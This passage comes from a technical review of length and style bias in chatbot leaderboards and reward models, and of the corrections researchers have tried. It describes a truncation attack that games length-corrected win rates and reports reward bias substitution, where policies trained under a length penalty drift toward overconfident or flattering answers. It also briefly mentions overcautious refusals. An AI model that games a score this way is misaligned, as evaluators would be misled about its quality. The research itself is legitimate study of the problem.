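Style control and the length-controlled win rate both predict the outcome of a hypothetical comparison in which the longer answer is shortened and the voters choose again. The prediction can be wrong if something the regression omits affects both an answer's length and the verdict. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better.

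Suppose voters respond only to useful detail, and each standard deviation of extra detail adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. If the correlation between length and detail is 0.6, a regression that includes length but not detail would give length a weight of about 0.3, even though length has no effect of its own.

| Model | Extra detail | Extra length | Actual chance of winning | Chance after adjustment |
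|---|---|---|---|---|
| More informative | 1 standard deviation | 0.6 standard deviations | 62% | 58% |
| Padded | None | 0.6 standard deviations | 50% | 46% |

The adjustment subtracts 0.18 from both models' log-odds. This removes over a third of the informative model's advantage, even though voters had good reason to prefer it, and lowers the padded model's score even though its extra length won it no votes. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because none of its variables measure what the extra words contain. AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length, has the same limitation.

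If difficult instructions lead to longer answers and also change the model's chance of winning, the instruction term in AlpacaEval's regression, γ_x, can attribute some of that change to difficulty instead of length. But γ_x measures only how hard the instruction is for the baseline. It has the same value for every model's answer to that instruction, so it can't identify an answer that is long because it covers a complication that other answers leave out.

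The length weights also come mainly from answers that are unusually long or short for a given model, so they may not apply to consistent differences in length between models. A usually brief model may write a long answer because a question needs it, while a verbose model writes long answers to everything. A weight learned from the brief model's occasional long answers could be too large or too small for the verbose model.

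If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, AlpacaEval's regression could not separate the effect of length from that of the model. The penalty on φ would then make it attribute most of the advantage to the model, leaving the effect of padding largely uncorrected. The length difference varies more in real answers, and the correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from being asked for detail.

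### Features outside the regression

A length adjustment also leaves other biases in place. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Setting the length difference to zero would not remove any bias a judge has toward its own wording.

Dubois and colleagues tested for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, on a small scale by ranking five models with three judges. All three judges produced the same order, although the win rates varied. Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with the baseline when it was its own judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged. Self-preference may not explain the whole gap, because Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a higher win rate than the other judges did. Dubois and colleagues note that adding terms to their regression can account for other biases,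 but someone first has to identify and measure the relevant features.

A long list of features may still miss much of what people respond to. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including academic papers, code, jokes and short stories. It compared how well explicit criteria and a model trained on the full text predicted people's choices.

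Researchers tested how well different methods could predict which stories on a Reddit writing forum were popular. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. Eight explicit criteria scored 0.607 and 144 scored 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would not raise the score above 0.668. A model trained on the full text scored 0.79, which fell towards 0.73 as they removed the effects of up to 70 features they considered spurious.

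So even 144 criteria left out part of what predicted readers' votes, and a four-feature adjustment such as Arena's probably leaves out more. When two people examined texts that the full model scored much higher than the explicit criteria did, they often noticed clear writing, surprise and novelty, so the missing part is not necessarily bias. Most of the qualities they noticed should count in a leaderboard's rankings, and simple counts cannot easily separate them from style.

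### Changing what the score measures

Even perfect regression estimates would not settle whether length should count. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption suits a developer who plans to set a word limit for every model. Someone choosing a chatbot will get answers at their usual length, and may care more about which chatbot's answers people prefer as written.

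Spangher and colleagues controlled for spurious features in their data in three ways: by analysing groups of texts that were alike in the feature, by deleting surface features such as signatures and web links, or by subtracting the feature's predicted effect from a model's scores. They note that controlling for length, topic or genre changes what is measured, because the resulting model predicts choices conditional on those attributes.

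The raw Arena ranking estimates which model's answers voters prefer, while the style-controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if the answers were equal in length and formatting. Two models can therefore swap places between the rankings without either ranking being wrong. The style-controlled ranking is a better measure of quality only if length and formatting are irrelevant to quality, or if removing credit for padding improves the ranking more than removing credit for useful detail and clear presentation harms it.

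Votes alone can't show whether a feature is irrelevant to quality. Spangher and colleagues used statistical tests to find suspicious features and also asked a language model whether each one reflected a text's selection or context instead of its quality. For instance, horror prompts might attract more first-person stories and more upvotes. First-person writing would then predict votes because of the genre, and adjusting for genre would remove the association. With length, some of the association comes from detail that readers value, so there is less agreement about what to remove. Comparing the results with external benchmarks, as Zilinskas and colleagues did for the French rankings, is one way to check the choice.

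### Corrections as targets

A developer who knows a correction's formula can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues tested this with GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and truncated the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers were nearly useless, so the raw win rate was 3.7%.

A simple length correction gave these answers a win rate of 25.9%. The model did badly when its answers were much shorter than the baseline's and well when the lengths matched, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. The penalty on φ is meant to prevent this by making the regression attribute more of the losses to the model. It lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2% without noticeably affecting the win rates of ordinary models.

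Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate combines separate averages for instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter. A length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Rank correlation with Arena | Variation under requests for concise or detailed answers | Gain from truncating bad answers |
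|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced score is especially vulnerable to truncation because a few good answers can make up one of its two groups and so count for half the result. Length control did best on the first two measures, but normalisation was harder to exploit in this way.

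This truncation attack would not have helped GPT-4 on the length-controlled leaderboard, where its versions scored between 30% and 38% with their ordinary answers. But a developer could look for a method that damages the answers less, and the corrected score might not withstand it. Researchers have since found ways to manipulate such scores as well.

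## Removing length and style from the training reward

Correcting a leaderboard for length changes the ranking but not the models. To change what a model learns, a developer has to correct its training signal. Researchers have tried correcting the reward model's scores, the reward model itself, the preference pairs, and the DPO loss.

### Changing the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

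corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer and α is the penalty per character. A common choice for α is 0.001 points, so 1,000 extra characters (about 170 English words) lower the score by one point. One point determines the outcome of most comparisons if the reward model's scores usually lie within a point of each other, but few if they are spread over 20 points.

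*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this penalty on eight reward models that ranked the 184 language models on AlpacaEval. The penalty usually brought the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and did not improve another's. A fixed penalty also assumes that reward rises linearly with length, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that this is wrong for longer answers.

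Huang and colleagues propose estimating the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|)

A simple estimate of b at a given length is the average score of answers of about that length. Suppose answers of 400 characters score 0.5 on average and answers of 900 characters score 1.4. If a 400-character answer scores 1.2 and a 900-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.8, subtracting the averages leaves 0.7 and 0.4, so the shorter answer now scores higher. The full method replaces the simple average with locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. The method requires no human votes or retraining, and calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

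The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the average score at each length includes some real quality, and the method subtracts that too.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Calibration reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21 and left some models preferring shorter answers. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points in average accuracy comes from using the penalty and calibration together. Four models became slightly less accurate. Calibrating for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

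They also used the calibrated scores for training. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with DPO. Compared with uncorrected scores, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following give more convincing evidence of better quality, since most of them don't reward length. In one setting, DPO with uncorrected scores lowered Gemma's average on these benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3. The penalty and calibration both reduced such drops.

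### Changing the reward model

A developer can also try to keep the reward model from learning about length in the first place. *Loose lips sink ships* trains two models together on the same preference pairs. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, uses a higher learning rate, and receives text blurred by random noise, so it can pick up little beyond coarse features such as length. Their combined output predicts each vote. Once the small model captures how length affects the votes, the combined prediction improves less if the main model learns it too. The developer then discards the small model and uses the main one as the reward.

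With a policy based on Alpaca, PPO against an ordinary reward model raised average answer length from 513 to 689 characters, while PPO against the main model raised it only to 586. On a limited number of samples, human annotators gave the policy trained against the main model a 57% win rate over the other, counting ties as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell but did not disappear, and for one of the three reward models it fell only from 0.26 to 0.24.

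ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does something similar inside a single model. The network has two output heads whose sum predicts the vote:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y)

ODIN trains one reward, r_L, to correlate with length and penalises a second, r_Q, for any correlation with length. The developer drops r_L before reinforcement learning and trains the policy on r_Q alone. Unlike *Loose lips sink ships*, ODIN measures length directly, so it is clearer what the discarded reward captures.

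Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model to compare it with their own method. The policy trained with this version wrote answers half as long as those of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Its raw win rate was 11%, compared with 28% for the ordinary policy and 26% for the model before reinforcement learning, and correcting for length did not close the gap. This is weak evidence against ODIN itself, because a competing team built this version on a different base model.

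Two other methods change how the reward model is trained. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the researchers had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, the more strongly regularised models ranked shorter answers higher. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains the reward model on augmented data so that it can distinguish people's preferences about an answer's meaning from requirements on its length. This is also useful for teaching language models to follow explicit length instructions, which the researchers found fine-tuned models often fail to do.

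Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust neuron activity while the reward model scores an answer, without changing its trained weights. They chose five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they identified the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature, then fixed those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. They reason that these neurons mediate the effect of an answer's style on its score, so holding them constant should block that effect.

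Shinoda and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model FsfairX, using each correction that requires no retraining.

| Correction to FsfairX | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Calibration by local regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
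| Fixing neurons | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The penalty and calibration made answers shorter and achieved the highest length-controlled win rates, but they lowered the raw win rate. Fixing neurons improved both win rates slightly and hardly changed the length, so it may have helped for reasons other than removing length bias. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, fixing neurons raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while calibration raised it to 86.0%.

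### Changing the preference pairs

If longer answers win more often in the training data, one remedy is to balance the data by length. Singhal and colleagues selected pairs so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount about as often as it was shorter by that amount. On Stack, the policy then produced shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning, and the simulated annotators preferred them. On RLCD, however, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

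Kim and colleagues created pairs of answers that differed in length or content, but not both. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, while others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a reward model scored a long answer A above a short answer B because of A's length. They ran comparisons in which only the length of an answer had changed, and classified the original pair as length-biased if the model scored B higher in more than half of them. About 47% of pairs were length-biased. For these, they added training pairs in which B beats A′, a version of A cut to B's length, which teach the model that A's advantage came from its length. They also added pairs in which A beats A″, a version as long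 as A but with worse content, which teach it that content still matters.

Training an existing reward model on about 412,000 such pairs raised its accuracy from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena pairs where voters had preferred a much shorter answer. Guessing would give 50%, so the model no longer favoured the longer answer but still could not identify the better one. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, rising from 49% to 51%. Even so, the policy trained with it improved its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B from 19% to 37% and its raw win rate from 28% to 33%, while its answers became 45% shorter.

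The raw win rate is encouraging because shorter answers usually lower it. But no person compared A′ with B. The label comes from a change in a reward model's ranking, and a weak reward model's ranking may change because the rewrite removed something useful or because the model's scores are unreliable. The longer answer won in every original pair, so this correction can only push towards shorter answers.

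Training on ties avoids the need to decide which answer should win. A tie consists of two answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, with each labelled as the winner half the time. If m is the difference between their rewards, the average loss on the tie is

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero and rises to 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so it penalises the model for preferring either answer.

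Adding 20 ties between answers that are equally correct but differ in length to the earlier 20-pair example lowers the best-fitting score for length from 1.12 points to 0.35. The score for correctness rises from 1.52 to 1.59. The chance that the longer of two correct answers wins falls from 75% to 59%. If the extra text in each tie is only padding, a model that can distinguish useful detail from padding can still reward useful detail.

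*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth adding. It cites a theoretical result that reliance on spurious features can persist no matter how many pairs a developer collects, because the reliance comes from the distribution of the data. Their analysis assumes a simple policy with fixed features. The models in WorldPM could learn new features during training, which may be why they relied less on length as the data grew.

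To create ties, Moya and colleagues take a preferred answer, alter its spurious features and pair it with the original. A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both versions the same reward. Otherwise its effect depends on how large the difference is and on whether correcting it also reduces the policy's reliance on spurious features elsewhere. Calculating this precisely requires gradients and the curvature of the loss, which are expensive for a large model. Under a simplifying statistical assumption, however, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

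m · tanh(m/2)

so a developer can just choose the ties with the largest reward differences. A tie with a difference of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2. Moya and colleagues report that selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones, including in large language models. The theory strictly applies only when the ties have little total weight in training, because each tie changes the value of the others.

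### Changing the DPO loss

Park and colleagues (2024) put the length penalty into DPO's objective. The policy then maximises the average reward minus α|y| and minus the usual KL penalty. Rearranging the solution as in ordinary DPO gives

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The new last term accounts for part of the preference when the preferred answer is longer, so the policy learns less from that pair. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.005 per token, a pair gets a weight of 0.27 if its preferred answer is 200 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 200 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues report that length-controlled win rates improved by up to 20% on summarisation and dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge.

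SimPO (Meng and colleagues, 2024) removes the reference policy and defines an answer's reward as its average log-probability per token:

reward = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

DPO adds up contributions from every token, so a long answer has more chances to build up a large reward. SimPO removes this advantage by dividing by the answer's length. Its loss also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. SimPO still trains on the same votes, so if people preferred the longer answers, it trains the policy to make those answers more probable.

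### Naming the correlate in advance

Most of these methods work only for a feature that the developer has already identified.

| Method | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, or length term in DPO | A measure of the feature and the size of the penalty |
| Calibration by local regression | A measure of the feature and a set of scored answers |
| ODIN | A measure of the feature during training |
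| *Loose lips sink ships* | No measure, but the feature must be easier to learn than quality |
| Fixing neurons | A measure of each feature and labelled pairs for choosing how many neurons to fix |
| Counterfactual pairs and ties | A way to change the feature without changing quality |
| SimPO | Nothing, but it adjusts only for length |

*Loose lips sink ships* comes closest to avoiding the problem, but its small model may also absorb simple features that do make an answer better, and the developer can't easily tell what it has absorbed. The other methods remove only the features the developer names. Correcting for length and bold text would not remove a preference for the phrase "rather than", and a length penalty may even shift optimisation pressure onto confident wording.

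Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, reduce how much the developer has to know. Their method starts from a list of candidate features, such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis, and works out which of them matter for a particular set of answers. It changes only the last layer of the reward model, which calculates the score as

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers by which the model represents the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. An encoder trained on natural differences and controlled rewrites estimates how much of each feature an answer contains. For feature a, let C_a be the covariance between h and this estimate. The edit is

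w_new = w − λ · [ (w · C_a) / (C_a · C_a) ] · C_a

The product w · C_a is the covariance between the score and the feature. Setting λ to 1 reduces this covariance to zero on the data used to calculate it. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each feature, looking for the value that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a limit.

For a new dataset, the method uses only the answers and their original scores. It ranks the features twice, by how strongly they vary with the score and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies the top-ranked edits. With 100 answers from each subset of the data, it selected the same edits as with the full dataset in 89% of trials.

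| Benchmark (average of five reward models) | Original | Fine-tuned on augmented data | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Choosing an edit for each dataset usually worked better than always applying the edit that had done best on the original training data. Choosing per dataset gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 for the fixed edit, but the fixed edit did slightly better on RM-Bench-Hard.

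The edits also helped in training. Reinforcement learning with the unedited reward model lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, the average rose only to 285 words. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.3 out of 10 after training with the unedited model and 4.5 with the edited one. For a Llama model, the two ratings were almost identical.

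The developer no longer has to know which feature is causing problems in a particular dataset, but that feature still has to be on the list.

### When the longer answer is better

Bu and colleagues (2025) report that correcting reward models for length can lower their accuracy on prompts that call for a long answer. Some newer reward models that penalise long maths solutions may have the same problem.

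Shinoda and colleagues measured a related effect on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the more elaborately styled answer is correct and pairs where it is wrong. An unbiased reward model should be about equally accurate on both. GRM in the table is a second, smaller reward model.

| Correction | FsfairX, styled answer correct | FsfairX, plain answer correct | GRM, styled answer correct | GRM, plain answer correct |
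|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| Calibration by local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 47.6% |

Calibration nearly removed GRM's bias but reversed FsfairX's, so that FsfairX did much better when the plain answer was correct than when it was wrong. Its overall accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 71.3%. The trade-off was better on RewardBench, where calibration made FsfairX lose 1.7 points when the longer answer was better and gain 8.0 when the shorter one was.

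The reversal may occur because calibration pools answers to different prompts. Preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the overall level of scores can vary from prompt to prompt. If coding questions tend to receive both long answers and high scores, the regression will attribute the high scores to length, and calibration will penalize the longer of two answers to the same question too heavily.

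The developers of these methods offer some safeguards against the problem. Huang and colleagues point out that calibration reverses few choices when a reward model has little length bias, and that a developer can weaken the correction by multiplying the estimated bias by a constant below 1. Liu and colleagues limit how much an edit may reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues include pairs of equal length so that the reward model keeps learning about content. None of these safeguards accounts for how much detail a prompt needs. Calibration, for example, subtracts the same amount from a 500-word answer whether the user asked for a travel plan or the capital of France.

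To set the strength of a correction, a developer needs test pairs in which the longer or more styled answer is the right one. Two of the three benchmarks in the BiasReducer results, RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, focus on cases where style and the preferred answer conflict, so an edit that reversed the bias could also score well on them. If FsfairX were tested only on the RM-Bench pairs where the plain answer is correct, calibration would appear to improve it by 30 points.

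## How suppressing one correlate can strengthen another

A developer who corrects a reward model for length usually checks that its scores now depend less on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this check can miss a serious failure, which they call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and each carries some information about quality. Removing one from the reward leaves the policy under the same pressure to score highly, so it may exploit another more. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found that suppressing one shortcut made image recognition models rely more on others.

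A policy under a length penalty is likely to substitute confidence for length, because hedging takes words. It can use fewer tokens by leaving out "I think" or "records differ", and reward models tend to favour the unhedged answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models became much less accurate when the correct answer contained a phrase expressing doubt. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it states a higher numerical confidence.

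A length penalty might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This result is observational, and when the models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts, the verdicts had no reliable association with length.

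### The gap between audit data and the policy's answers

Suppose a developer measures several features of the answers in the audit data and uses a linear regression to predict the reward model's scores from them. Let φ_i be one feature, such as length, and g_i its weight in the regression. The simplest correction, called a projection, subtracts that feature's contribution:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − g_i · φ_i(x, y)

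If the developer repeats the regression on the same answers, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The subtraction guarantees this result, so the correction would pass this test even if it made the trained policy worse.

The policy's behaviour depends both on these weights and on how features correlate in its answers. Optimisation changes the average of each feature according to its covariance with the reward, so a bonus for length also affects any feature correlated with length.

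For example, suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. Longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and slightly better (0.3), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed and β = 1, the optimal policies have these averages:

| Feature | Original reward | Reward with length subtracted |
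|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reward gives confidence the same weight in both columns. Confidence rises because the length bonus had favoured long, hedged answers, and the corrected reward no longer does. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, subtracting length would leave confidence unchanged. If they were positively correlated, confidence would fall. A correction can therefore cause substitution, but does not always do so.

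Rescaling the reward can also strengthen the remaining features. Some training pipelines divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable. If three independent features each contribute a variance of 1 to the reward, removing one reduces the standard deviation from 1.73 to 1.41. Dividing by the smaller number gives each of the other two 22% more weight.

Park and colleagues' work on DPO shows how audit data can differ from the policy's answers. The reward implied by an ordinary DPO policy correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the policy's own answers. Adding a length penalty to the loss made answers shorter, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 settings.

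### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and in the average of any spurious feature that the correction did not target.

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
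|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A policy's answers can improve while also becoming more flattering or overconfident. A developer who measures only quality and length won't notice the second change, and can easily mistake the result for a complete success.

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because the feature was partly useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of them produces better answers than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as the detail that comes with length.

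The labels can be misleading. An increase or a decrease in another correlate counts as substitution, so a correction that made answers better, shorter and less flattering would be labelled a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome it. A correction that only removed padding could count as having no effect, unless the measure of quality includes the reader's time.

### Training with a length penalty

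To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They scored the answers with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty strength, with different random seeds, on prompts from UltraFeedback.

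They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where a model had to write its own answer and state the probability that it was correct. To test for sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
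| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with no penalty and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell, while confidence rose by only 4 points. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

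Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the decline. Wrongly scaled probabilities don't fully explain it either, because rescaling them would not make the model's answers more accurate.

The experiment gives weaker support for the claim that optimisation pressure moved onto confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the policy's more confident answers higher, and the policy could also have exploited other features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same reward model and found that it favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger language model disliked, including invented supporting details. A policy that learned to invent details might lose accuracy whether or not it sounded more confident.

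Another possibility is that the penalty taught the model to answer without working through the question first. The paper's appendix does not rule this out, because it reports the length of answers to UltraFeedback prompts but not to TriviaQA questions. The MMLU results don't rule it out either, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. This explanation is perhaps less likely for trivia, because trivia depends more on recall than on reasoning and the test asked for the answer and its probability in one reply. Lamparth and colleagues could check by comparing the lengths of the TriviaQA answers, or by telling every policy to reason before answering.

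They also did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions. They think an increase is unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with a known correct one. But a refusal would fail that comparison, so more refusals would lower accuracy. Yet they cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who saw overcautious refusals late in training with a similar length penalty.

The strongest penalty made answers considerably shorter than they had been before training, so it may have rewarded brevity as well as cancelling a preference for length. Its effect on accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. The weaker penalty brought the average length back to 188 tokens, close to the original 192, and had no statistically clear effect on confidence or TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues regard it as an intermediate case that they could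 not measure precisely with four runs.

The classification also depends on the measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy, which makes the substitution harmful. If they had used MMLU accuracy, the substitution in the same policies would have been neutral. They did not assess whether the policies got better or worse at answering UltraFeedback prompts, the kind of task on which they were trained.

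The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it capped answers at 256 tokens during training. Its results may therefore not apply to larger models that write at length. The website for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists *Reward Bias Substitution*, but nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply as of October 2026.

### Calibration under best-of-n

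Lamparth and colleagues also retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length from answers to many prompts and subtracts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best, with and without the correction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 after calibration when all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

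As with the reward model FsfairX, this may happen because calibration pools answers to different prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length among answers to either of the following prompts, but are higher for answers about coding.

| Prompt | Words in answer | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Simple factual question | 200 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
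| Coding task | 300 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Coding task | 400 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

A straight line fitted to the four original scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend from the scores reduces the pooled correlation to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one. The correction has created a bias against length that the pooled correlation doesn't show. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score from those of its answers before estimating the slope. In this example the slope would then be zero, so the correction would correctly leave the scores unchanged.

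The next table shows the AlpacaEval results for the five reward models. It also includes a linear probe, a correction that Fein and colleagues developed. The probe averages the difference between the reward model's internal representations of long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes that direction from the representation of each new answer. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers picked with the correction to those picked without it, so 50% means no change.

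| Reward model | Original correlation within prompts | Correlation after calibration | Win rate after calibration | Correlation after probe | Win rate after probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
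| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

Calibration made the within-prompt correlation with length negative for all three Skywork models and more negative for the Allen model. It significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. The changes in win rate were small, and the within-prompt correlation predicted them poorly. For example, the smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest bias against length, but its picks improved.

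On the maths problems in GSM8K, all five correlations within prompts were positive after calibration, and four were stronger than before. This could happen if harder problems received longer answers and lower scores, because calibration based on the pooled estimate would then add points for length. The accuracy of the Allen model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four models changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

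These results show that a correction can pass a pooled test and still make selection worse. They don't demonstrate substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the selected answers had become more confident or flattering. The two clear failures on AlpacaEval could equally be overcorrections.

The probe did better than calibration on most reward models, perhaps because it learns from answers to the same prompt. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* tested calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model, and three of its five authors also helped develop the probe. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

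### What an audit can and cannot prove

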